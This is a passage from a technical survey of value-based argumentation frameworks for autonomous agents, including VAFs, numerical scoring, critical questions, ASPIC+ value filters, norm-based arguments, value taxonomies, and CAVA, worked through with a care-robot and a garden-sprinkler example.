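| Every value of plan 1 ranks at least as high as some value of plan 2. | no |
| For every value of plan 2, some value of plan 1 ranks at least as high. | yes |

The first two conditions fail because nobody has compared workers' well-being with economic development. Under the first criterion, plan 1 would win if it did nothing for the workers, so its benefit to them counts against it. The third criterion avoids this problem and selects plan 1. Teze and colleagues attribute this choice to the second criterion, but their definitions support the third. They suggest trying several criteria in turn when the first ones do not settle the choice.

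Plan 1 is also credited with protecting the environment, which is questionable because the plan repairs damage that it caused. The fertiliser subsidy makes the water quality poor, and the controls then make it good again. The harm isn't counted because each action lists only the values it promotes, not the values it harms.

### What numbers add and what they hide

Numbers make every pair of options comparable. *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* (Zurek and Mokkas, 2021) gives each option a level between 0 and 1 for each value it promotes. A function then adjusts each level for the value's importance, which can change with circumstances. In the paper's example of a mobile device, battery charge matters little while it is plentiful, but as it falls from 45% to 20%, its adjusted level drops from 0.42 to 0.02.

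To combine two adjusted levels x and y, Zurek and Mokkas use the formula x + y − xy, and they repeat it for each further value. Suppose that staying at home promotes productivity to 0.5 and saving money to 0.4, while going to a party promotes fun to 0.6 and friendship to 0.4. The scores are:

home: 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

party: 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76

The party wins, though nobody has said whether fun matters more than productivity. A designer ordering every subset of ten values directly would have 1,024 subsets to consider. With numerical levels, the order follows from the levels and the adjustment functions.

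Numbers can also represent how much is at stake, so the robot can distinguish a skipped heart drug from a skipped vitamin tablet, which it could not do with a single ranking of values. If telling the doctor promotes safety to degree 0.8 for the drug but only 0.1 for the vitamin, and keeping quiet promotes autonomy to degree 0.4, the robot reports only the skipped drug.

The tradeoff is that several small benefits can outweigh a large one. Suppose that telling the doctor promotes safety to 0.7, and keeping quiet promotes autonomy to 0.4, privacy to 0.3 and trust to 0.3. Keeping quiet scores 0.706 and wins by 0.006, a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in anyone's estimate of trust. The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the values. If autonomy alone scores 0.4, listing the same benefit again as "privacy" raises the total to 0.64. In a VAF, by contrast, no number of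 arguments from lower-ranked values can defeat an argument from a higher-ranked one.

Zurek and Mokkas limit such trade-offs by letting the agent set a minimum level for each value. In their example, John wants both happiness and frugality. Staying thirsty falls below his minimum for happiness, and buying two beers falls below his minimum for frugality, so he drinks one. A care robot could reject any option that fell below a set level of safety, however well it scored on everything else.

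Someone still has to supply the levels, the adjustment functions and the minimums, and Zurek and Mokkas leave open whether these are easier to obtain than a set of preferences. If a patient says that privacy comes before convenience, the robot can repeat that reason in an explanation, but few patients could say whether their privacy is worth 0.3 or 0.4.

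## Building the arguments from actions, rules and norms

The report has so far taken the care robot's graph, d → c → a ⇄ b, as given. But the robot's verdict depends on how someone worded the four arguments, drew the attacks and attached the values. Researchers have proposed several ways to build the arguments from simpler materials: a model of what each action does, a set of premises and rules, or a set of norms.

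### A scheme for arguments about action

Atkinson and Bench-Capon begin with an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Someone has to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train will get them there, so they conclude that they will catch the 2.30. Both premises can be true and the conclusion can still be unwise, because an earlier train may be safer, or the journey may have unwelcome side effects or rule out something they would rather do. The conclusion is also a decision rather than a prediction, since the train may be cancelled.

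The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton treats reasoning of this kind as presumptive. An argumentation scheme is a pattern whose premises support the conclusion until someone raises a "critical question" that has no good answer. Walton's scheme for action contains only a goal and an action that achieves it. If someone points out another way to reach the goal, the scheme gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore add the value that makes the goal worth pursuing, and separate the result of the action from the goal. Arguments in their scheme have the form "in circumstances R, do A, which brings about S, which realises goal G, which promotes value V".

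| Part | Argument a | Argument b |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The patient has missed a pill and the doctor does not know. | The patient has missed a pill and asked for privacy. |
| Action | Tell the doctor. | Keep it private. |
| Result | The doctor knows tonight. | Nobody else learns of it tonight. |
| Goal | The patient gets medical advice tonight. | The robot has honoured the request. |
| Value | safety | autonomy |

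Written out like this, argument a can be attacked at several points. Argument c, that the doctor cannot act before tomorrow, attacks the step from the result to the goal, but not the value or the claim that the message will arrive.

### Critical questions as a source of attacks

Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions. They added the last one later to cover the actions of other people. An unfavourable answer to a question produces an argument that attacks the original argument. The table applies all seventeen questions to argument a.

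| | Question | Possible objection to telling the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are the circumstances as described? | The patient took the pill and the sensor missed it. |
| 2 | Would the action have the stated result? | The message would go to a doctor who has retired. |
| 3 | Would the result achieve the goal? | The doctor cannot act before tomorrow (argument c). |
| 4 | Would the goal promote the value? | The pill was only a vitamin tablet. |
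| 5 | Is there another way to get the same result? | The nurse could inform the doctor. |
| 6 | Is there another way to achieve the goal? | The robot could ring a pharmacist. |
| 7 | Is there another way to promote the value? | The robot could remind the patient again. |
| 8 | Is there a side effect that demotes the same value? | The patient would start hiding pills. |
| 9 | Is there a side effect that demotes another value? | Telling goes against the patient's wishes. |
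| 10 | Would the action promote another value too? | Telling would also reassure the family. |
| 11 | Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? | The robot could keep it private (argument b). |
| 12 | Are the circumstances possible? | No pill was due today. |
| 13 | Is the action possible? | The robot has no connection to the surgery. |
| 14 | Is the result possible? | The doctor is on a flight until morning. |
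| 15 | Is the goal possible? | Nobody gives medical advice at night. |
| 16 | Is the value legitimate? | Safety is not a value this robot may act on. |
| 17 | Could other people's actions lead somewhere else? | The doctor may not read the message. |

How b should be read depends on whether it comes from question 9 or question 11. Question 9 produces an objection, which attacks the proposal to tell the doctor but doesn't recommend an action. If b comes from question 11, it is a rival proposal, so the two proposals must attack each other. A designer who records which question each argument came from therefore knows which accepted arguments are instructions.

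The questions also help label the arguments with values. Objections about what is true or possible get the value "truth", so they succeed for every audience. A reply to question 7 has the same value as its target, so ranking the values can't settle the choice between telling the doctor and reminding the patient again. An answer to question 10 can help in such a tie by showing that one option serves a further value, though it isn't an objection to the action.

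Argument d, that an on-call line answers within the hour, does not come from the list of questions, because those questions apply to arguments for actions and c is a claim about the facts. The designer needs another method for arguing about facts, such as the defeasible rules that Teze and colleagues use.

### A model of what each action promotes and demotes

A program cannot ask itself whether a side effect demotes a value unless it has a record of side effects and values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon supply one by extending a kind of state-transition diagram that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek introduced in 2005. The original diagram contains:

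- a set of states Q, with an initial state q₀;
- a set of agents, each with its own actions;
- a function ρ that gives the states in which each action is possible;
- a function τ that gives the state resulting from a joint action, which consists of one action by every agent at the same time;
- a set of basic propositions, and a function π that lists which of them are true in each state.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a set of values V and a function δ. For a move from state q to state q′ and a value v, δ(q, q′, v) is + if the move promotes v, − if it demotes v and = if it does neither. They call the result an AATS+V.

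In the care robot example, the agents are the robot and the medical staff. In q₀ the patient has missed a pill and only the robot has noticed.

| Robot | Medical staff | New state | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tells | respond tonight | q₁: the patient gets advice tonight | + | − |
| tells | do not respond tonight | q₂: the doctor knows, but there is no advice tonight | = | − |
| keeps quiet | do nothing | q₃: the robot has honoured the request | = | + |

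A program can now find arguments by looking for plus signs. Formally, the scheme requires a joint action that changes the truth of some proposition and promotes some value. The first row meets this condition for safety, which gives argument a, and the third meets it for autonomy, which gives argument b. The second row gives the objection in c, because the robot chooses only its own action, not whether anyone responds. Argument d is a reason to expect the first row instead of the second.

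The program can construct an argument only if the proposition in its goal changes. The goal of b is "the robot has honoured the request", which is false at the start of the evening and true at the end. If the designer had instead written "the matter is private", that proposition would have been true throughout, and the program could not have constructed b. Autonomy would then appear only as an objection to telling, and the robot would have no argument for staying silent.

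Assigning the signs also requires judgement. The table marks silence as neutral for safety, since the patient is no worse off than in q₀. Someone who compares silence with what the robot could have done would mark it as a minus, and question 9 would then produce an objection to b. Each move gets just one sign per value, so if telling brings advice tonight but leads the patient to hide pills next week, the designer has to decide whether telling promotes safety overall.

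In the formal version, ten of the seventeen questions (1 to 4, 8 and 12 to 16) contradict a condition the argument had to meet to exist, so a robot with a single model will never raise them against its own arguments. They come up only if another person or system has a different model, or if the robot doubts its own. A robot can answer the other seven, which concern alternatives, other values and other people's actions, by searching the model it already has.

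### From single actions to plans

Atkinson and Bench-Capon test the method on an old puzzle in which a farmer has to cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds. The boat holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer leaves them alone together, the chicken will eat the seeds and the dog will eat the chicken. The farmer ranks keeping the chicken and seeds first, progress second and the dog's company last. Choosing the best move at each step, without looking ahead, solves the puzzle. When taking the seeds or the dog would make equal progress, the farmer takes the dog for company.

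The values here partly replace a search program. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat returning to an earlier state as worse for progress than rowing something back across the river, because rowing something back may be part of a solution. With a simpler definition of progress, the farmer might have got stuck. Few designers of care robots will know the solution in advance and so be able to define the values to suit it.

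In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) build arguments about whole plans instead. Their robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user. It ranks safety first, staying in good condition second and the neighbour's privacy third.

| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Take a shortcut through the neighbour's garden | nothing | privacy |
| Take the normal path and cross the road away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
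| Take the normal path, use the crosswalk and step through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

Each entry under "promotes" gives an argument for the plan, and each entry under "demotes" gives an argument against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. Arguments against plans do not attack one another, because the robot can reject several plans at once. The ranking then determines which attacks succeed. The safety argument for the third plan defeats the objection about getting wet, and the safety objection defeats the second plan, so the robot takes the crosswalk and gets its feet wet.

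Because every attack is mutual, no extension can contain both a recommendation of a plan and an objection to it. Luo and colleagues prove that all the recommendations in an extension concern the same plan. Their method also avoids comparing sets of values, which Teze and colleagues found difficult, because it compares arguments one value at a time. However, it treats an overridden objection as defeated, whereas Atkinson and Bench-Capon would keep it as something to acknowledge.

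A plan that promotes no value has no argument in its favour, even if it achieves the goal and harms nothing. If a dry, legal route left all three values unaffected, the robot would have no argument for taking it and would still walk through the water. A designer could fix this by counting the goal as a value, or by giving every workable plan a weak argument.

### Premises that depend on a person's values

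These models attach values to whole arguments, and everyone starts with the same arguments. In *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, Zurek and Wyner (2022) point out that people choose which propositions to argue from. For example, two buyers reading the same description of a camera will pick out different features to justify their purchases. Zurek and Wyner therefore attach values to propositions and use each agent's values to filter the propositions available to that agent.

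*Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024) adds this filter to ASPIC+, an established system for constructing arguments. An ASPIC+ argument is a chain of rules that starts from premises. Premises are either ordinary premises or axioms, which cannot be attacked. Rules are either strict or defeasible, and only defeasible rules allow exceptions. Besides undercutting and rebutting, ASPIC+ has a third kind of attack, "undermining", in which the conclusion of one argument contradicts an ordinary premise of another.

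The filter needs two sets of numbers. ValLimit(α, v) is the minimum that agent α sets for value v. ValProp(α, v, p) is the weight that α gives proposition p with respect to v. The agent keeps p unless its weight falls below the minimum for at least one value:

α rejects p ⇔ ValProp(α, v, p) < ValLimit(α, v) for some value v

Zurek and Wyner use coffee to explain the minimum an agent requires of a value. Someone with a high minimum for taste sends back a bad cup, while someone who cares little about taste drinks it. An agent can also be indifferent to a value, which then has no effect on the proposition.

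Suppose p is the proposition that a missed pill is the doctor's business. With the numbers from Wallner and colleagues' first example, the filter gives:

| | Safety: weight and minimum | Autonomy: weight and minimum | Keeps p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 | yes |
| Patient | 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 | no |

When an agent rejects an ordinary premise, its negation replaces it in that agent's premises, and the agent loses every defeasible rule that uses the premise. If telling the doctor depends on p, the patient cannot construct argument a, but can undermine the doctor's version of it by replying that the matter is not the doctor's business. In a longer example from Wallner and colleagues, neither of two agents has any conflict among its own arguments, and the only attacks are between one agent's arguments and the other's. Zurek and Wyner go further by letting two logically compatible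 arguments conflict when each contains something the other person's values exclude.

### Disagreement about ends and about the facts

Wallner and colleagues explain how the filter differs from a VAF by citing Perelman, who wrote that people argue both about the ends to consider and about the "characterisation of facts". A VAF represents the first kind of dispute, in which the patient and the doctor disagree only about how to rank safety and autonomy. The filter represents the second kind, in which they disagree about whether the missed pill is a medical event or a private matter.

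Law has many disputes of both kinds. In *Pierson v Post*, a New York case from 1805 that Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson because Post had never possessed the fox. The minority opinion held that hunting vermin is useful and deserves protection. A judge who valued clear rules of possession more than encouraging useful work could reject that argument, which would be a disagreement about ends. A judge who regarded fox hunting as a gentleman's sport would not have had the argument at all. *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* (2024), by Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon, uses this effect to explain split decisions, in which judges disagree about the outcome or reach the same outcome for different reasons.

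A care robot should ask different questions depending on whether the patient and the doctor disagree about ends or about what kind of event a missed pill is. In the first case, their rankings are enough to predict their verdicts. In the second, reversing the patient's ranking doesn't change the patient's verdict, because the patient's graph doesn't contain the argument that the new ranking would favour.

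People can also agree on a conclusion without agreeing on any reason for it. Suppose someone could deny that the robot has a duty to report either because the patient's wishes settle the matter or because one missed pill is harmless. The patient's values exclude the second reason and the doctor's exclude the first, but both conclude that the robot may keep quiet. Wallner and colleagues define the collective result as the set of arguments that belong to every agent's grounded extension, so here it includes the shared conclusion but neither reason. They prove that such a result never contains a conflict, though it may not be admissible. If a relative objects that the robot has a duty to report, the patient and the doctor can each answer, but they have no answer in common, so the robot would have to explain the joint decision differently to each of them.

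A filter on premises also allows wishful thinking, which VAFs exclude by ranking truth first. Zurek and Wyner say that the filter concerns what an agent can accept given its values, not what is true. Wallner and colleagues give the example of an argument for killing half of humanity to prevent overpopulation, where one might grant every premise and still refuse to argue that way. But their system also adds the negation of the rejected premise, and they prove that this negation always belongs to the agent's grounded extension. If "the patient missed a pill" were an ordinary premise, an agent whose values excluded it would accept that the patient had not missed one.

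A designer can prevent this by making the sensor's report an axiom, because values do not filter axioms. Then nobody can challenge the report, even if the sensor was wrong. Wallner and colleagues exempt axioms from filtering because, if two agents had contradictory axioms, neither could attack the other's, and the system could not represent their conflict.

The filter does not need a ranking of values, but it does need many numbers. For three people, five values and a hundred propositions, it needs 1,500 weights and 15 minimums, minus any that people leave blank because they are indifferent. A VAF needs one label per argument and one ranking per person. Values also stay private in Wallner and colleagues' model, because others see only the resulting arguments. This is realistic for people, but a value-aware system has to explain its behaviour in terms of values, so it would have to keep the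 weights and disclose them.

### A formula and a value on each argument

*Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019) proposes a compromise between a fully abstract graph and a full system such as ASPIC+. Each argument has a value and a claim written as a propositional formula, but the reasons for the claim remain abstract. The paper combines Bench-Capon's VAF with a framework by Esther Anna Corsi and Christian Fermüller, which uses the formulas to find attacks that the designer forgot to draw.

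The main principle is that an argument that attacks a claim also attacks anything that implies it. If an argument attacks "the doctor or the nurse will help tonight", it must also attack "the doctor will help tonight". Corsi and Fermüller consider several further principles and reject some. One rejected principle would require every argument that does not attack a claim to attack its negation, but having no objection to "the line is open" is no reason to object to "the line is closed". Accepting their full classical set of principles would turn the logic of argumentation into ordinary classical logic. Jeromela uses the weaker set that Corsi and Fermüller consider more plausible.

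With values added, an inferred attack reaches only arguments that have the same value as the original target. In Jeromela's example, which uses the values progress and tradition, an argument attacks "a or b" made in the name of progress, so it also attacks "a" made in the name of progress. The principle does not extend the attack to "a" made in the name of tradition. This restriction is hard to justify, because whether two claims contradict each other does not depend on why someone makes them. The values should matter afterwards, when the ranking determines which attacks succeed.

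The method also requires the designer to add arguments that nobody has put forward. For each value, every part of a compound formula must appear as the claim of some argument with that value. Jeromela's example starts with seven arguments and needs three more. One of them has the claim c, which previously appeared only inside "if b then c". In the version Jeromela analyses, nothing attacks this new argument, so c follows without any premises under every ranking. Similarly, a robot given the rule "if the line answers, the patient is safe" might end up with an unopposed argument that the patient is safe. A designer would have to check the added arguments by hand and supply the missing objections.

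Jeromela then considers a dilemma about a self-driving car, but finds propositional logic too weak to express it satisfactorily. He therefore analyses the dilemma with Dung's framework and a VAF instead of the new framework.

### Norms as the source of arguments

Hospitals, care homes and families already have rules, so a designer can build arguments from those instead of from a model of actions. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, each stakeholder in a smart home has its own norms. Under the parents' norms, the home should call the parents and not the police, but under the legal norms it should call the police. Applying these norms to the situation produces two conflicting arguments. A further argument can undercut one of them on the grounds that its norm does not apply.

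The care robot's graph can be rebuilt in this way from four rules:

- n₁: if a patient misses a pill, tell the doctor (serves safety);
- n₂: if a patient asks for privacy, keep the matter private (serves autonomy);
- n₃: if nobody can act on a report tonight, n₁ does not apply;
- n₄: if the doctor is away, then normally nobody can act on a report tonight.

The missed pill triggers n₁, which gives argument a, and the patient's request triggers n₂, which gives argument b. The doctor's absence triggers n₄ and then n₃, which gives argument c, which attacks the use of n₁. The on-call line is an exception to n₄, so argument d attacks c. The direction of every attack now follows from the rules, and each argument for an action takes its value from the norm behind it. But the designer has to write down the exceptions as well as the norms, because without n₃ the robot could not take the doctor's absence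 into account.

van Berkel and Straßer (2022), in *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*, provide a general foundation for this approach. They start from input/output logic, which represents a norm as a pair consisting of a condition and what the norm requires when the condition holds. Their Deontic Argument Calculi are systems of proof rules that generate arguments from such norms and match the results of a large class of input/output logics. The aim is to show why an obligation holds despite norms to the contrary, as well as that it holds. van Berkel and Sabatini (2026), in *Proof-Search for Normative and Doxastic Reasoning and Its Use in Logical Argumentation*, continue this work with methods of proof search, which a program needs if it is to find the arguments itself.

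*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) resolves conflicts between norms by ordering the arguments by preference and then deciding which attacks succeed by the same rule as a VAF. Because an argument may rest on several norms, ordering the arguments requires comparing sets of norms. The paper allows two standard methods. Under the "elitist" method, a set is weaker if at least one of its norms ranks below every norm in the other set. Under the "democratic" method, a set is weaker if each of its norms ranks below at least one norm in the other set.

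The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a hospital protocol ranks above a care-home rule, which ranks above a family custom. One argument uses the protocol and the custom, and its rival uses only the care-home rule. The elitist method makes the first argument weaker because it relies on the custom, which ranks lowest. The democratic method makes the rival weaker because the protocol outranks its only norm. Deriving the ranking of norms from the values they serve would still require choosing between the methods, and it would bring back the problem of arguments that serve several values.

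Unlike a bare list of priorities, values can nevertheless explain why one norm should override another. Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil use values to justify norms and to decide when and how an agent should break one, with an example from road traffic. A care robot that had to break its reporting rule could use the same reasoning to choose between saying nothing and telling a nurse. Van Berkel and Josephine Dik presented a paper on combining norms and values, *Reasoning with Values in Norm-based Argumentation*, at the 2026 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law.

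A norm can still fail to promote the value it is labelled with, as the reporting rule n₁ would if patients responded by hiding their pills. A transition model can expose this mistake if the designer includes the patient as an agent and marks the states that result from hiding pills. Collecting norms is quicker than building a model of consequences, but without such a model the robot has no way to check the norms' labels.

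## Giving values concrete meaning and adapting them to context

A VAF uses only a value's place in the ranking. If someone replaced the word "safety" with "blue" throughout the care robot's framework, both in the label on argument a and in the ranking, the robot would still tell the doctor.

Montes and colleagues raise this objection against machine ethics in general, calling such values "inert labels". Their examples include an argumentation-based agent by Liao, Anderson and Anderson, but not VAFs. Zurek and Wyner criticize VAFs directly on similar grounds, finding the relation between an argument and its value "opaque".

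Marking each action with a plus or minus for each value helps only a little. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2010), in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, point out that if two agents disagree about whether a move promotes fun, each can only report the sign in its own table. The table also needs m × n² entries for n states and m values, so twenty states and five values require 2,000 judgements. They propose breaking each value down into more concrete aspects. If one house buyer says that fun means living near the centre and another says it means living near nature, they can argue about those meanings.

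Montes and colleagues propose turning values into situation-dependent goals that an agent can satisfy to varying degrees. An agent that values equality could measure it by the Gini index, a standard measure of how unequally a society divides its wealth. The importance of the value sets the threshold for acting, so an agent that cares more about equality tolerates less inequality before it acts.

### From fairness to something a program can measure

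Osman and d'Inverno define a value by a hierarchy, which they call a value taxonomy:

𝒱 = (N, E, I)

N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I is a function that gives nodes a degree of importance. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are properties that a program can check, which can appear only at the bottom of the graph. A node can have several parents. For example, equal treatment is part of both equality and social justice. Properties can also concern actions themselves, so a designer could include a rule against lying, whatever the consequences of the lie.

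Their main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A group of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they did not want members who constantly asked for help and never offered any. This did not suit a community supporting older people, who should feel free to ask without volunteering. There, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy puts both readings under "fairness" and grounds them in three properties:

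- p₁ compares a member's requests for help with the member's offers.
- p₂ compares the requests with the number of times others chose the member to help.
- p₃ measures how far the division of tasks among volunteers departs from an even one.

Properties sometimes need revision too. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that starts with p₂ and finds that this property stops some people from asking for help merely because nobody accepts their offers. The community then adds p₁.

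The ratio in the formula for p₁ is inverted. The formula requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1, and the score rises with this ratio, so a member who asks for ten favours and offers one scores higher than a member who asks for one and offers ten. Dividing offers by requests corrects the mistake, which nobody could have found if the value had been given only as the label "fairness".

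In the example, importance runs from −1 (opposition to a value) to 1. A parent's importance must be an average of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno derive this from three requirements: the order of the children should not matter, a parent whose children all have the same importance should have that importance too, and raising a child's importance should never lower the parent's.

Adapting the taxonomy to a context means keeping the nodes and changing their importance. The community supporting older people gives p₁ and p₂ an importance of 0 and p₃ an importance of 0.9. Osman and d'Inverno then remove the irrelevant branch from the diagram and give fairness 0.9. This is correct only if the calculation also excludes that branch. Including it would give fairness (0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.45, and a community with strong views about one kind of fairness would appear to care only moderately about fairness.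 They leave for later work how a system should obtain the importance of each property in a new context.

### Priorities that depend on the situation

The taxonomy measures how well behaviour fits a value, but it does not produce arguments. Gorgias, an argumentation system available since 2003, adapts arguments to the situation, although it does not represent values. *GORGIAS* (Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis, 2018) explains that a user states which options are preferable in a given situation, and that statements about more specific situations override those about more general ones. Its example is a shopping assistant that buys one kind of food each week.

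| Situation | Preferred options |
|---|---|
| the main weekly shop | lamb, pork, chicken or fish |
| pork and chicken are cheap | pork or chicken |
| they are cheap and it is winter | pork |
| they are cheap and the chicken is local | chicken |
| they are cheap, it is winter and the chicken is local | chicken |

The user has to supply the last row, because the two rows above it disagree and neither situation is more specific than the other. A program can't always find the answer by choosing between the options in those two rows, because a user might want lamb on special occasions and chicken when unwell, but fish when unwell on a special occasion.

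Gorgias turns these statements into rules that give one argument priority over another, and further rules that rank the priority rules. The Gorgias-B tool writes the rules automatically. The system can then report that the user prefers local chicken even in winter, but not what the user values about it.

In *A Context-based Argumentation Framework with Values* (Yu, 2020), each context has its own norms, values and rankings, and people can try to change the context during an argument. Yu illustrates this with Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow. While the conversation is about hunger, the crow ranks food first and keeps her beak closed to hold the cheese. When the fox changes the subject to her beauty, she ranks vanity first, sings and drops the cheese. Yu's framework lets each participant decide whether to accept a new context by considering the values attached to it, so the crow could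 have refused the change. If a care robot accepted new contexts too readily, a relative could change its verdict by redescribing the situation, without answering any of its arguments.

### The parts of a CAVA model

CAVA (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment) joins a hierarchy of values to arguments about what to do. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *CAVA*, take the priority of specific contexts from Gorgias and much of the hierarchy from van der Weide and colleagues. A model has seven parts:

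- values, which are abstract and include one "root value" at the top;
- features, which the agent can observe or measure;
- options, among which the agent chooses;
- influences, which are arrows from features to values and from values to more abstract values;
- perspectives, which are preferences;
- a function that lists the possible states of each feature;
- a function that gives the state of each feature that each option would produce.

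The influences contain no loops, and every path along them ends at the root value. Either features or other values can influence a given value, but not both. The root may represent a single ultimate value, such as utility, or only mark where the designer stopped, so CAVA is neutral on whether all values reduce to one.

Perspectives come in two kinds. A feature-level perspective ranks the states of one feature from the standpoint of a value. For example, "watered" ranks above "not watered" from the standpoint of the value of a working garden. A value-level perspective ranks the features or values that lead into a value. Either ranking may be partial, which allows for values that cannot be compared.

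An argument consists of an option, a feature and a chain of influences from that feature to the root. There is one for every option and every chain, whether or not the option's effect is desirable. The attacks have to weed out the bad ones. To find out whether argument X attacks argument Y:

1. Find a value that appears in both chains and has a perspective.
2. Compare what leads into that value in each chain. If it is the same feature, compare the states that the two options would produce. Otherwise, compare the two features or values themselves.
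3. X attacks Y unless the perspective prefers Y's side of the comparison.

If the chains meet at several values, the check starts with the most concrete one. The first preference for Y's side cancels the attack, even if a more abstract value would favour X.

CAVA's attacks already take preferences into account, so they correspond to defeats in a VAF. But in CAVA, two arguments that meet only at a value without a perspective do not attack each other, even if one recommends acting and the other not acting. In a VAF, two arguments that attack each other still do so when nobody has ranked their values.

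An argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it. An option is credulously acceptable if at least one acceptable argument supports it. It is sceptically acceptable if substituting it for the option in any acceptable argument produces another acceptable argument. Such an option does as well as its rivals on every consideration raised by an acceptable argument.

### The sprinkler in dry weather

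McKinlay and colleagues illustrate the method with an automatic garden sprinkler. It serves two values: functioning, which depends on whether the garden is watered, and conservation, which depends on how much water the sprinkler uses. Functioning ranks above conservation. The two options and two chains give four arguments.

| Argument | Option | Chain | Effect in dry weather | Effect in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
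| A1 | turn on | watering → functioning → root | watered | watered |
| A2 | leave off | watering → functioning → root | not watered | watered |
| A3 | turn on | water use → conservation → root | some water used | some water used |
| A4 | leave off | water use → conservation → root | no water used | no water used |

In dry weather, A2 and A3 are poor arguments. A2 recommends leaving the sprinkler off because of what this does for the garden, but it leaves the garden dry. A1 attacks A2 because a watered garden is better for functioning, and A4 attacks A3 because using no water is better for conservation. A1 also attacks A4 because functioning ranks above conservation, and none of these attacks is mutual.

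McKinlay and colleagues list only these three attacks, but their definition also gives attacks from A1 to A3, from A2 to A3 and from A2 to A4. Two of these additional attacks connect arguments for the same option, which the definition allows. With or without them, A1 is the only acceptable argument, so turning the sprinkler on is sceptically acceptable and leaving it off is not acceptable at all.

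If the two values were unranked, A1 and A4 would both be acceptable in dry weather. Each option would then be credulously acceptable but neither would be sceptically acceptable, which is a dilemma in CAVA.

### Contexts, and the sprinkler in rain

A context in CAVA has a set of conditions and a set of changes to the model, which can be additions or removals. It becomes active when all its conditions are true. The default context has no conditions, so it is always active. One context is more specific than another if it has all the other's conditions and at least one more. When the two conflict, the more specific one prevails.

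The rain context applies whenever it is raining. It adds the fact that the garden will be watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and it removes the priority of functioning over conservation.

In rain, A1 and A2 attack each other under McKinlay and colleagues' definition. Only a preference for the target cancels an attack, and there is no preference here because both options leave the garden watered. McKinlay and colleagues instead say that this equality stops A1 from attacking A2. A4 still attacks A3. No other attacks remain, because the arguments about functioning meet those about conservation only at the root, which has lost its perspective.

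| | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks under the definition | A1 → A2, A1 → A3, A1 → A4, A2 → A3, A2 → A4, A4 → A3 | A1 ⇄ A2, A4 → A3 |
| Acceptable arguments | A1 | A1, A2, A4 |
| Credulously acceptable options | turn on | turn on, leave off |
| Sceptically acceptable options | turn on | leave off |

McKinlay and colleagues report that leaving the sprinkler off is sceptically acceptable and turning it on is not. A1 and A2 are both acceptable because they attack each other and so defend themselves, and A4 is acceptable because nothing attacks it. Leaving the sprinkler off passes the sceptical test because replacing "turn on" with "leave off" in A1 gives A2, which is acceptable. Turning it on fails because the same replacement in A4 gives A3, which is unacceptable.

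The mutual attack means that the acceptable arguments are not conflict-free, so they could not form an extension in Dung's sense. His preferred extensions would be {A1, A4} and {A2, A4}. The sprinkler would also stay off under this approach if it followed A4, the only argument in both extensions. Adding a clause that equal outcomes cancel an attack would make the definition match the text.

The rain context has to remove the priority of functioning. If it changed only the predicted outcome, A1 and A2 would still be level with each other, and both would attack A4 because functioning ranks higher. A4 could not attack them back, so only A1 and A2 would be acceptable. Both options would then be sceptically acceptable, and there would be no reason to keep the sprinkler off in the rain. In CAVA, a higher value overrides a lower one even when the options serve the higher value equally well.

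The care robot could easily have this problem. Suppose its designer grounds safety in whether the patient gets advice tonight and autonomy in whether the robot honours the request for privacy, and ranks safety first. If the doctor is away and there is no on-call line, neither option brings advice. CAVA would then rate telling the doctor and keeping quiet as equally good, even though telling would override the patient's wishes without getting them advice. The VAF avoids this because the fact that the doctor is away defeats the argument for telling, which leaves the patient's request undefeated. In CAVA, the designer would have to foresee the case and write a context that removes the ranking.

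### When two contexts disagree

With contexts, a system can treat a skipped heart drug differently from a skipped vitamin tablet, which it cannot do with a single ranking of values. For example, it can rank autonomy first in the default context and safety first in a context for heart drugs.

Problems arise when two special contexts are active together. Suppose another context puts autonomy first for patients in palliative care, and such a patient skips a heart drug. Neither context includes all the other's conditions, so neither is more specific, and CAVA does not allow a model to combine them. Adding a third context for patients in both situations would not solve this by itself, because the first two would still conflict. The system would have to leave those two out, but the definitions include no rule for doing so. The designer could instead limit the first context to heart drugs taken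 outside palliative care. Kakas and colleagues handle such cases more directly by asking the user for a preference about the combination.

Specificity also depends on how the designer writes the conditions. Heavy rain is a kind of rain, but a context with the single condition "heavy rain" does not count as more specific than one with the condition "rain". To make it more specific, the designer has to list both "rain" and "heavy rain".

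McKinlay and colleagues compare their contexts with those in *A computational framework for human values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023), the conference paper on the value taxonomy. They consider theirs an advance because a context can change the values and features themselves as well as their importance. Osman and d'Inverno can already do some of this, since they can add nodes to the general taxonomy and switch others off by setting their importance to zero. A clearer advance is that a CAVA context can change what an option is expected to achieve, as the rain context does.

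### Arguments that must defend themselves

CAVA drops Dung's notion of defence. An argument must answer every attacker itself, and no other argument can reinstate it.

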